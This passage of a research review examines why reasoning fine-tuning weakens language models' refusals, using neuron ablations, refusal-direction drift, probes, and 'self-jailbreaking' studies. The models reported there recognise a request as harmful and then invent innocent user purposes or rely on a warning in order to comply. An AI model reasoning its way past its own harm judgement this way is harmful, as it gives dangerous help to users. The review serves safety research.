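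Before and after training, the team gave each model 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored every response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The team calls the share of harmful responses the misalignment rate, but it is the same measure as an attack success rate.

Averaged over the eight models, the attack success rate rose by 0.94 percentage points after MATH401, 0.96 after MATH500 and 4.96 after GSM8k. The team attributes this to harder problems drawing out more varied ways of reasoning, including careless ones. But Qwen3-4B lost more refusal after the bare arithmetic of MATH401 (12.17 points) than after GSM8k (8.70).

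Fine-tuning on almost anything can loosen a model's refusals, so Yan and colleagues needed a control to isolate the effect of reasoning. They kept the text of the GSM8k problems but replaced each question with one the model could answer by copying. In one original problem, the model has to total the clips Natalia sold in April and May. In the control version, the question is what she sold, and the answer is "clips".

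The table gives the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, after training on the original problems and on the copying control. The last two columns are from a further experiment on reasoning style.

| Model | GSM8k | Copying control | Cleaned traces | Shortcut traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | −2.18 | −5.69 | +22.17 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +5.75 | −0.55 | −6.77 | +21.27 |
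| Mistral-7B | +11.28 | +7.16 | +0.30 | +7.66 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.29 | −4.77 | +1.00 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 | −3.66 | −2.07 | +21.07 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | 0.00 | −5.32 | −0.65 | +5.73 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +16.64 | +13.31 | +29.20 | +36.00 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.42 | −4.39 | −0.72 | +4.63 |
| Average | +5.27 | −0.05 | +1.83 | +14.85 |

(The GSM8k average is 5.27 here and 4.96 in the team's main results because the paper reports slightly different figures for two of the models.)

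The averages of +5.27 and −0.05 hide differences between models. Copying, the control task, raised the attack success rate of Mistral-7B by 7 points and that of Mixtral by 13, so most of the damage to those two came from fine-tuning itself. Half of the models hardly changed after training on GSM8k. But comparing each model with its own control gives stronger support for the team's claim. In all eight, training on the original problems left the model less safe than training on copying did, by 3.3 to 10.9 points.

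A weakness of the control is that it changes answer length as well as reasoning. A copied answer is one short sentence, while a GSM8k solution runs to several lines, so length might explain part of the difference.

### Shortcuts in the reasoning

The last two columns of the table address length. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini edit longer chains of thought for the GSM8k problems into two versions of similar length, both with the original final answers. One version added what the team calls effort-minimizing patterns, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess, relying on familiar shortcuts or following only part of the instructions. The other removed these patterns.

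All eight models became less safe after training on the shortcut traces, by 14.85 points on average. After training on the cleaned traces, five became safer than they had been before any training. The large gap between shortcut and cleaned traces remained in every split of the data by sentence complexity, formality, word length and word count, so surface features of the writing probably don't explain it.

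This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning and safety compete for the same resources. The cleaned traces teach the same maths at similar length, so if learning to reason used up capacity that refusal needs, both sets of traces should have damaged safety. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on traces full of unsupported justification learns to justify things without support, and does the same when a request is harmful. Yong and Bach's reasoning models behave much like this when they invent innocent purposes for their users. If this explanation is right, the harm comes from this habit, and a model could learn to reason well without becoming less safe.

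Yan and colleagues answer that the style of the traces affects how much the two abilities interfere. In Qwen3-4B, the safety activations shrank 27.66% less after training on cleaned traces than after training on shortcut traces, and the maths activations grew 42.76% less. This answer keeps the idea of interference but implies that it can be avoided. It also doesn't explain Mixtral, whose attack success rate rose by 29.20 points even with the cleaned traces.

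### Thinking mode on and off

Yan and colleagues also looked for the conflict without training anything. They ran four Qwen3 models with thinking on (slow thinking) and off (fast thinking). On HEx-PHI, thinking raised both the attack success rate and, to varying degrees, the score on maths problems:

| Model | Attack success, thinking off | Attack success, thinking on | Maths accuracy, off | Maths accuracy, on |
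|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.39% | 22.94% | 8.33% | 35.09% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.76% | 15.72% | 15.00% | 43.14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.63% | 23.12% | 11.67% | 42.86% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.41% | 14.10% | 41.67% | 42.11% |

The attack success rate also rose in all four models on two other sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AgentHarm. Qwen3-30B-A3B became nearly twice as likely to give a harmful response while barely improving at maths, so in that case the loss of safety wasn't a trade-off for better reasoning.

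With thinking off, the prompt contains an empty pair of markers where the chain of thought would go. In the later layers of Qwen3-4B, activations at these markers separated requests the model would refuse from those it would answer. With thinking on, the two groups overlapped throughout the chain of thought. The team traced part of the difference to particular attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. With thinking off, these heads drew on the empty span, and disabling them reduced the refusal signal more than disabling random heads did.

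Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on GSM8k left this attention pattern almost unchanged. The heads still attended to the empty span, but the refusal signal there dropped by 44% in the later layers, from 0.336 to 0.188. This is probably the most direct sign of erosion in the paper, although it comes from a single model.

Turning reasoning on can also make a model's answers safer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports this for Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning on data that contained harmful medical advice. With reasoning off, the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to between 8% and 54% of new medical questions, depending on how much of the training data was harmful. With reasoning on, the same models did so for 0 to 7%, so the chain of thought masked the damage that fine-tuning had done to the weights.

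### Neurons that serve both refusal and maths

To test whether safety and reasoning share neurons, Yan and colleagues first looked for the neurons that matter for refusal. They paired each HEx-PHI request with a copy that also stated a malicious purpose. Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses to 22.94% of the originals but only 5% of the explicit copies, so the versions in each pair contained the same request and differed mainly in whether the model refused. For each pair, the team measured every MLP neuron's activation on both versions and listed the neurons whose activation increased most in the explicit copy. They called the neurons that appeared on every list safety-critical neurons.

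The team then tested causation by switching off the safety-critical neurons, which raised the attack success rate by 13.26 points on average and lowered maths accuracy by 18.19 points. Switching off equally many random neurons lowered the attack success rate by 2.19 points and maths accuracy by 7.32. The team concluded that the neurons behind refusal also support mathematical reasoning.

The maths result may simply be because neurons that fire strongly are important for nearly everything, in which case switching them off would hurt translation or general knowledge just as much. Yan and colleagues tested only maths, so their results can't show that refusal has any special link to reasoning.

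*NeuronTune* (2025) compares about 2,000 safety neurons with about 2,000 neurons for general usefulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It finds 64 to 104 in common, depending on the selection threshold, or roughly 3 to 5% of either set. This is several times what chance would produce, since two random sets of that size from the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons would share about nine. Safety and general usefulness therefore seem to rely partly on the same neurons, but most of the neurons in each set are not in the other.

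### Measuring the entanglement

Yan and colleagues measured how far training trades one ability for the other with a score called reciprocal activation shift (RAS). It combines two averages over neurons. The first covers neurons that fire less on harmful requests after training, and the second covers neurons that fire more on maths problems:

safety loss = average of |(before − after) / after × before|

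maths gain = average of |(after − before) / before × after|

RAS = 2 × safety loss × maths gain / (safety loss + maths gain)

The last line defines RAS as the harmonic mean of the safety loss and the maths gain, so it is high only when both are high. If both are 0.4, RAS is 0.4. If they are 0.7 and 0.1, RAS is only 0.175, although their ordinary average is still 0.4. A high RAS therefore means that the safety activations shrank and the maths activations grew.

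Because the first line of the formula divides by the activation after training, a neuron that nearly switches off adds a lot to the sum. A neuron whose activation falls from 2 to 1 contributes 2, while one that falls from 2 to 0.1 contributes 38. A few neurons of the second kind could dominate the score.

The team calculated RAS at eight checkpoints during GSM8k training and correlated it with the change in attack success rate. They did this for the four ordinary models and compared RAS with several alternatives:

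| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS, safety-critical neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| RAS, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Shift in output probabilities | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |
| Maths gain alone | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Safety loss alone | 0.48 | −0.46 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 0.08 |

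RAS has the best average correlation with lost refusal, and the contrast with random neurons is good evidence that the safety-critical neurons are special in some way. But in the last two rows, the safety loss, which should measure the damage directly, hardly correlates with lost refusal on average, while the maths gain correlates nearly as well as the full score. Activations on maths problems probably grow steadily during training, so if the attack success rate rises over the same checkpoints, the two will correlate whether or not one causes the other. In Phi3.5-Mini, where shortcut traces raised the attack success rate by 21 points, the correlation is only 0.30, which is weak evidence with eight checkpoints.

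### Reasoning and safety as opposing directions

GSM8k solutions are short, and modern reasoning models aren't trained on them alone. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on 10,000 long reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model. After training, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 20.33% of HEx-PHI requests, up from 10.00%, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 25.33%, up from 13.33%.

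To explain the rise, the team computed two directions in each parent model. The safety direction runs from activations on compliant replies to activations on refusals. The reasoning direction runs from activations on wrong solutions to activations on correct ones. From the middle layers onward, the two were slightly opposed, with a cosine similarity of about −0.13. Moving a model's activations one unit along the reasoning direction would therefore move them about 0.13 units away from refusal, and more than 98% of the movement's squared length would be perpendicular to the safety direction.

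There are reasons to doubt even this small effect. The correct solutions were reference answers, whereas the models had written the wrong ones themselves, so the "reasoning" direction may partly reflect who wrote the text. Reasoning scores also barely changed. On a test of graduate-level science, the 3B model went from 29.69% to 28.57% and the 7B model from 33.26% to 35.71%, so it is hard to argue that better reasoning made these models less safe.

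Movement along the safety direction doesn't consistently match the behaviour either. In the 7B model, activations on harmful requests moved away from refusal in every layer identified as most relevant to safety, by 7.08 on average. In the 3B model, they moved towards refusal in some of these layers and away from it in others, averaging −0.013, yet the 3B model lost almost as much safety as the 7B one. Before reasoning training, a probe could predict whether either model would refuse, but afterwards a newly trained probe could not do so from any layer.

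Zhu and colleagues describe reasoning-induced misalignment as conditional. They found no such loss of safety with preserved reasoning in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, or in the 3B Qwen model when it was trained on a different set of maths problems. Their description seems right, because a conflict built into how language models work should appear more often.

### The refusal direction during fine-tuning

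Researchers have looked for erosion in the refusal direction as well as in neurons. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models on a mixture of 6,659 short reasoning examples and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. At each checkpoint, they recomputed the refusal direction and measured its cosine similarity to the original.

The refusal direction drifted in all three models, and it drifted most during the first pass through the data. The drift grew with depth in the Llama models and peaked in the middle layers in Qwen2, though the deep layers of all three drifted strongly. The team suggests that early updates do the most damage because the model's errors, and so its weight changes, are largest at the start.

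Drift that accompanies lost refusal needn't cause it, so the team tried to prevent the drift. They added a penalty to the training loss whenever the projection of a training example onto the original refusal direction moved away from its starting value. The table gives the average attack success rate over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty early on | Early penalty plus 1,000 safety examples |
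|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 6.12% | 61.18% | 28.82% | 20.49% | 12.88% |
| Llama 3 | 5.73% | 71.30% | 62.70% | 37.88% | 9.15% |
| Qwen2 | 18.91% | 69.09% | 36.27% | 33.52% | 17.58% |

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the penalty reduced the drift and attacks succeeded less often. The models also learned the reasoning task as well as they did with ordinary fine-tuning, after which Llama 2 scored 66.0%, compared with 66.4% with the early penalty. When Llama 2 trained on GSM8k alone, ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 6.12% to 51.40%, while the full method held it to 9.46% with almost no loss in maths accuracy.

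However, the penalty restricts how activations change at every layer and on every training token, so it may protect refusal by limiting change in general rather than by preserving the refusal direction specifically. The light penalty also did little for Llama 3. A strong penalty kept on throughout training reduced task scores, as the erosion view would predict, but applying it only at the start avoided that reduction.

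When a projection falls, activations may have moved away from a refusal region that is still in place, or the region itself may have moved. *RefusalGuard* measures these two changes separately, using its cone of refusal directions. It first holds the parent's cone fixed and measures how strongly harmful requests still activate it. It then finds the cone again in the fine-tuned model and compares the two.

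In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the refusal cone and the model's resistance to attacks deteriorated together over 1,000 steps of standard fine-tuning. The attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. The alignment of harmful requests with the original cone fell from 0.91 to 0.63, and the size of their projection onto it fell by 32%. The drift between the old and new cones, which is 0 when they span the same space, rose to 0.31. Activations within the cone also became more concentrated in one component, whose share of the total grew from 31% to 53%. The damage was most severe in layer 16, about halfway through the network.

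Penalising updates inside the original cone kept the alignment at 0.84, the drift at 0.11 and the attack success rate at 12%. However, the main analysis of these internal changes used deliberately harmful training examples, which train the model directly against refusal in a way that maths problems don't. Separate runs on GSM8k support the behavioural result. Attacks on the Llama model succeeded 34 to 39% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 3.5 to 5% with the penalty.

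### Drift without lost refusal

If drift in the refusal direction makes models unsafe, a model whose direction has drifted further should refuse less. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found a clear exception. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in sequence (code, summaries of German text and science questions), then measured the refusal direction.

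They compared plain fine-tuning with two ways of protecting refusal, both of which mixed 500 extra prompts, some harmful and some harmless, into each task. In the first, which they call exposure, the model trained on refusals to the harmful prompts and helpful answers to the harmless ones. In the second, called distillation, the model learned to match the original model's output probabilities on the same prompts, rather than to reproduce reasoning traces.

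The table gives the length of the refusal direction, recomputed for each model, and its cosine with the original direction. The last column shows causal concentration, the paper's term for the share of refusals that disappear when the model's own direction is removed.

| Model and training | Attack success rate | Length | Cosine | Refusals lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 2.89 | 1.000 | 42% |
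| Mistral, plain | 69.6% | 2.08 | 0.737 | none (refusals rose) |
| Mistral, exposure | 1.0% | 2.44 | 0.718 | 19% |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 2.92 | 0.976 | 32% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 2.77 | 1.000 | 69% |
| Llama, plain | 38.3% | 2.43 | 0.891 | 65% |
| Llama, exposure | 1.2% | 2.51 | 0.827 | 6% |
| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 2.79 | 0.995 | 71% |

The plain fine-tuning rows look like the erosion view. The direction rotated by about 43 degrees in Mistral and 27 degrees in Llama, it became 28% and 12% shorter, and the models became less safe. But exposure to refusals rotated the direction even further in both models and cut the attack success rate to about 1%. Anyone who looked only at the cosine would have ranked these among the most damaged models. (They had other problems. The Mistral model refused 66.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 13.0%.)

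The causal column shows that models can come to refuse in different ways. In Llama after plain fine-tuning, refusal still depended on the refusal direction about as much as before, even though the direction had weakened and rotated. After exposure, removing the direction made almost no difference, although the model refused every harmful request in the test. Refusal may have come to depend on several directions, or on one at a different layer. The authors tested a single layer in each model and say they can't tell these possibilities apart.

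A defender of the erosion view could fairly reply that exposure teaches refusal directly, so it can build new refusal mechanisms while the old ones decay, whereas reasoning training usually contains no refusals to learn from. If so, drift could still cause lost refusal in ordinary fine-tuning, but it could not serve as a measure of safety. A researcher who finds that a reasoning model's refusal direction has rotated still has to check whether the model refuses, and whether its refusals depend on that direction.

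Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test reasoning models, and the other drift studies trained on short reasoning examples, ordinary dialogue or harmful data. Only Zhu and colleagues used long reasoning traces, and they found the drift along the safety direction in one of the two models that lost safety. All of these teams used supervised fine-tuning, and none measured the refusal direction before and after RLVR.

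### Whether the conflict is avoidable

The strong version of the erosion view holds that better reasoning necessarily reduces safety, while the weaker version holds that it often does under ordinary training. The cleaned traces and the penalties both count against the strong version, as does *Beyond SFT* (2025), which describes safety-focused reinforcement learning in models that already reason. The resulting models were safer than their starting points, and they beat models fine-tuned on safety examples on both safety and reasoning tests. If refusal and reasoning competed for a fixed supply of neurons, it would be hard to improve refusal this much without hurting reasoning.

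*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) proposes a different kind of conflict, in which reasoning masks the safety mechanism without destroying it. Removing reasoning-specific neurons from two R1 distills made the models give fewer harmful answers, while removing random neurons made no difference. If safety had been erased, removing reasoning shouldn't bring it back. But a model that reasons badly may just be worse at producing a usable harmful answer. The two distills also descend from parents without safety training, so it isn't obvious what safety mechanism the reasoning was hiding, unless they picked one up from the distillation data.

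Yan and colleagues suggest reducing the damage by limiting changes to the safety-critical neurons during training and by filtering out traces with bad reasoning patterns. Both suggestions assume that a model can gain reasoning ability without losing refusal, so their argument does not depend on the strong version of the view.

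## The view that models still recognise harm but no longer act on it

A model can stop refusing harmful requests while still recognising that they are harmful. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they trained models to accept harmful instructions, and some researchers think reasoning training has much the same effect. On their account, a reasoning model recognises that a request is harmful but answers anyway, because this recognition no longer leads it to refuse. The disconnected successor in the toy example represents this case.

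The view is most convincing for models whose parent models refused harmful requests. Training on a thousand science questions and puzzles is unlikely to teach a model that credit card theft is fine. It also doesn't seem to have destroyed the s1.1 models' concept of harm, since they label harmful requests correctly and often raise objections to them while reasoning. Yong and Bach make the fullest case for this view in a paper published at ICLR 2026.

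### Requests that models call unsafe and answer anyway

Yong and Bach sent 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to nine reasoning models and to the models they treated as their parents. They fixed each chain of thought at 500 tokens. GPT-5 then scored the final answer, without the reasoning, from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help), and any score above 1 counted as a successful attack. The jump in harmful answers, from under 5% to 60% or more, depends on this scoring.

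The threshold is low, since a score of 2 covers mostly useless answers that contain one real detail. But the low threshold doesn't explain the result for s1.1-7B, because in a later experiment about 90% of its answers scored 3, which means an accurate outline with some gaps.

Some of the parent models are also questionable as baselines. The R1 distills raise the usual problem of parents without safety training, and Nvidia's Nemotron model was compared with an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, although its immediate parent was an R1 distill. The s1.1 models give the cleanest comparisons.

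When the team asked directly, the reasoning models still called nearly all the requests unsafe. This is good evidence that they haven't forgotten which requests people consider harmful, but it has two weaknesses. All 313 requests were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The question also prompts the judgement, and a model that can work out that a request is harmful when asked may never do so when it is simply trying to answer.

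Reblitz-Richardson gives a more specific reason to separate refusal from moral judgement. In an experiment on OLMo-3 that swapped activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs, refusal depended specifically on harm, while moral judgement drew on much more of the model's moral content. Such a model could lose the narrow signal that triggers refusal and still judge a request correctly when asked. The causal test covers only one model, and a consistency check suggested that Llama's refusals also draw on broader moral content.

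### Objections in the reasoning text

Yong and Bach found that models also mention harm without being asked, which answers the complaint about prompting. They studied what they call self-jailbreaking, in which a model reasons its way into a harmful answer even though the user hasn't tried to trick it. In more than 85% of these cases, the model correctly stated in its chain of thought that the request was harmful or illegal. They used GPT-5 to identify the self-jailbreaking sentences. When they checked its labels against their own annotation of 250 chains of thought, GPT-5 had found 93% of the self-jailbreaking ones, and about 94% of its detections were correct.

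The 85% figure partly reflects how the team selected the cases, because the instructions to GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as rationalising by a model that clearly understands the request is harmful. Self-jailbreaking also accounts for only 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. If the two figures are multiplied, between about a sixth and a half of the harmful answers followed reasoning that both noted the harm and explained it away. Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may explain the rest.

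Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found a much larger share. They took 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes many disguised harmful requests, and used one model to judge whether the reasoning had identified the risk and another to judge whether the final response was harmful. Nearly 80% of the unsafe responses came after the model had recognised the risk, and for DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%. The team then sorted these cases by how the model had got past its own objection:

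| Model | Took the request to be innocent | Answered with a warning | Faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.9% | 57.0% | 2.1% |
| R1 distill, Llama-70B | 39.2% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 57.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.6% | 58.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.9% | 59.0% | 4.2% |

The difference shown in the middle column probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Mao and colleagues count it as self-jailbreaking when a model decides a disclaimer is enough, while the types that Yong and Bach list all involve the model making an excuse, such as that the user is innocent or the scenario is fictional.

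The columns also support different explanations of lost refusal. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for labelling harmful reasoning, separates cases where the model recognises a request as harmful but complies anyway from cases where it argues that the request is harmless. A model that attaches a warning still treats the content as dangerous while writing it, as the view predicts. If the model instead decides that the user must be a student, it has lowered its estimate of harm, so the harm signal itself may have changed. For DeepSeek-R1, more than half of all unsafe responses carry warnings (57.0% of 93.7%).

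Models differ in how often they mention harm before giving a harmful answer. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that directly rewarded harmful answers, which is very different from training on maths. Models that had earlier been through character training wrote that the request was harmful, or questioned whether to answer it, before about 86% of their seriously harmful answers. GPT-OSS-20B did so before 24% of its own, and often gave no justification at all. What a model writes about harm therefore depends a good deal on its earlier training, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention harm doesn't show that the model failed to recognise it.

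### Compliance and perceived harm inside s1.1

Yong and Bach looked for more direct evidence in the activations of s1.1-7B. They computed two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness, from its parent model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

To compute the compliance direction, they gave the parent 100 questions from XSTest, a set of prompts that sound alarming whether or not they are harmful, such as the harmless "How to kill a Python process?" They used five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message) to instruct the parent either to help with everything or to decline everything. They then discarded replies that disobeyed and took the difference in means over the tokens of the rest.

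They built the perceived-harmfulness direction in the same way, except that the parent model had to classify each question as safe or unsafe, and the system prompts told it which to choose. The direction therefore separates replies in which the model was told to answer "unsafe" from replies in which it was told to answer "safe". This may not be the same as recognising harm unprompted.

The team scored each activation by its projection onto a direction, scaled as follows:

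score at layer l = (h_l · v_l) / |V|

where h_l is the activation at layer l, v_l is the direction at that layer and V is all the layers' directions joined into one long vector. Every layer is divided by the same number, so layers where the direction is stronger count for more.

The gap in compliance between s1.1 and its parent was already present at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and it emerged in the later layers. This is the paper's best support for the idea that training changed the response to harmful requests separately from any excuses the model later generates.

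The matching result for perceived harm is unclear. When Yong and Bach built the harmfulness direction from reply tokens, as above, the harmful requests had negative scores, which would mean that they registered as safe. When they built it from prompt tokens, both models' scores were highly positive. The view depends on the positive result, in which s1.1 initially registers the harm as its parent does. Yong and Bach reply that the harmfulness score falls by a similar amount at the same self-jailbreaking sentences with either direction. That supports their claims about changes during the reasoning, but it doesn't settle how much harm the model registers at the start.

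They tracked those changes sentence by sentence. In their main example, s1.1 reasons for 26 sentences about a request to create a website promoting white supremacy. Early on it notes that promoting hate is illegal in many places. It then suggests the user might be curious or writing a story, and later that they might be a student researching extremism. Around these sentences the compliance score rises and the perceived-harmfulness score falls, and the model ends by giving instructions.

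A single example could be a coincidence, so the team ran a controlled comparison on 102 hand-checked cases. Whenever s1.1 wrote a self-jailbreaking sentence, they paused the model and had it rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as self-jailbreaking. They left everything before the sentence unchanged.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
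| Rewritten | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

All six types of excuse moved both scores in the same directions. Assuming an innocent user lowered perceived harm the most (−4.1), and speculating about legal exceptions lowered it the least (−1.9).

Finally, the team pushed s1.1's activations back towards perceived harm right after a self-jailbreaking sentence. The model refused more often as the push grew stronger, and pushing the activations away from compliance had a similar effect. When the team restored roughly the perceived harm that the sentence had removed, the model refused the request in the white supremacy example, citing the law and ethics. These tests used only harmful requests, so they can't show whether the same push would also make s1.1 refuse harmless ones.

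Steering along either direction leads to refusal, as Zhao and colleagues found in ordinary chat models, but the two directions still seem to play different roles. Their average cosine similarity is only about 0.1. When asked to classify a harmful request, reasoning models answered "I cannot assist" if steered against compliance, but judged the request safe if steered against perceived harm.

### Whether the link has failed

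The steering result counts against the strict version of the view. If the later layers of s1.1 had stopped responding to the harm signal, strengthening it would have had no effect, as with the disconnected successor in the toy example. Strengthening it brought refusals back, so at least part of the link between the harm signal and refusal still works.

Yong and Bach also found that when they combined the harmful requests with self-jailbreaking sentences written by s1.1, the Qwen parent complied too, as did safety-trained models from other families. None of those models had been through s1.1's training, so the sentences can override the link between recognising harm and refusing even when training hasn't damaged it.

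A small change to the toy example fits these results better. Suppose the parent refuses whenever its harm signal is above 2, and a harmful request produces a signal of 4 (all numbers here are invented). Suppose also that reasoning training raises the threshold to 3.5, which represents the higher compliance score, and that each self-jailbreaking sentence lowers the signal by 1. The successor starts at 4, writes one such sentence, drops to 3 and answers. Adding 1 back to the signal restores the refusal. The parent would also answer, but only after two such sentences, which it rarely writes.

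On this reading, s1.1 recognises harm at first, but its reasoning has partly weakened that recognition by the time it answers, and it also needs a stronger signal to refuse. This is weaker than the claim that the model still recognises harm when it answers but doesn't act on it. That claim still fits cases in which a model answers with a warning, but Yong and Bach didn't examine the activations in those cases separately.

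### Directions borrowed from the parent

Yong and Bach computed their directions in the parent model because it follows system prompts better than s1.1 does, so it produces the contrasting replies that the method needs. But reasoning training may have created a new mechanism for compliance, or changed an old one, and directions computed in the parent can't reveal either change. They reply that the parent's directions successfully steer s1.1. This shows that s1.1 still responds to the old directions, but whether it complies could depend mostly on a new one.

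The evidence on this is better for harm than for refusal. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless XSTest prompts in four base models, then applied them unchanged to the R1 distills made from those models. Comparing the distills with their true parents avoids the usual problem with such comparisons. Tsatsos scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

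The borrowed probes had an AUC between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, and it changed by at most 0.011 on the distills. Yet distillation had rotated the direction from harmless to harmful prompts by 30 to 35 degrees. If this rotation had had its full effect, a borrowed probe would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between the two classes (the cosine of the angle), but it kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably into directions along which the prompts hardly differ, and those don't affect a probe.

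This result strongly supports the claim that distillation leaves the harm signal in place, and it suggests that a harm direction taken from the parent model can still work well in the distilled one. It is also a reason for caution in interpreting the rotated refusal directions in studies of erosion. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by about as much. A rotation of 30 degrees may therefore be a general effect of distillation.

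Tsatsos, however, probed for harm rather than refusal and measured no behaviour. Two earlier papers give reasons for caution about refusal results, particularly in Qwen models. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed refusal directions from resampled data and usually got nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.9. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B models with further training, the similarity dropped to between 0.7 and 0.8, so two estimates of the same direction could differ by about 40 degrees. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions at the end of the prompt overlap most in Mistral and Qwen. Yong and Bach took their compliance score for s1.1 at the end of the prompt, so some of the apparent extra compliance could be a change in perceived harm. But they built their directions from reply tokens, where Chua and colleagues found harmfulness and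 refusal directions well separated in all five model families.

### Refusal scores that fall at the end of the reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, then applied it at every token from the prompt to the end of the chain of thought. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, including several R1 distills, the probe's refusal score rose during the reasoning to about the level of well-aligned models and stayed there. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which close the reasoning and introduce the answer. Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did well on the tests, showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

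Yin and colleagues call the drop a refusal cliff and argue that these models intend to refuse until something suppresses the intention. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads in the deeper layers that work against refusal. Switching off a few per cent of the heads cut the attack success rate to below 10%. If they are right, this is a direct case of a signal surviving while its effect is blocked.

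The weak point is the probe's training data. The refusals came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the ordinary answers came from UltraChat, a set of everyday conversations. The data included no harmful requests that the model had answered, so the probe could do well by detecting harmful subject matter instead of refusal. Its high scores during the reasoning might show only that the model was thinking about a harmful subject.

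The topic of the request can't explain the drop at the end, because the request is still harmful at that point and a probe that detected only the topic would have kept scoring high. The probe was trained on activations at the final token, after the reasoning has closed, and there it seems to pick up something about the coming answer. That makes the drop less surprising, since a probe that predicts refusal at that token should give a low score when the model is about to answer. The interesting claim is that the model intended to refuse earlier, and to support it the team had to use the probe at tokens it had never been trained on.

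Yin and colleagues defend the probe by showing that it also did well on JailbreakBench, a different set of requests. This rules out the possibility that the probe only memorised the wording of AdvBench, but it could still be detecting the topic of a request, since the new requests are harmful too. The useful test would measure the probe's accuracy on harmful requests alone, some refused and some answered, but the paper doesn't report this.

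Joad and colleagues found some evidence for both sides. They computed a direction from harmful requests that a model refused and harmless ones it answered, the same contrast Yin and colleagues used. They concluded that this direction is specific to harm and doesn't capture refusal in general. Directions built from refusals of harmless requests matched it poorly (cosine similarity 0.39). But a direction built only from harmful requests, by subtracting the answered ones from the refused ones, matched it at 0.68, about as well as a second estimate of the original contrast did (0.70). So in the model they tested, the original direction still contained a good deal of information about whether the model would refuse a harmful request, even though it mixes harm with refusal.

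Probes for harm have generalised poorly outside their training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for malicious requests learn trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, and that simple word-counting methods perform comparably. Even the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues read at the instruction's last token can reflect something as trivial as which token ends the instruction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 pretraining runs, this token explained how far prompts extended along the direction. The paper dropped the direction as a comparison for refusal.

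Tsatsos's probes outperformed the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on XSTest, where harmless prompts contain the same alarming words as harmful ones, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. On OR-Bench, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous as harmful. When Tsatsos applied the probes to the distills, they flagged 38% to 68% of those prompts. The signal that survives distillation therefore partly reflects how harmful a request sounds.

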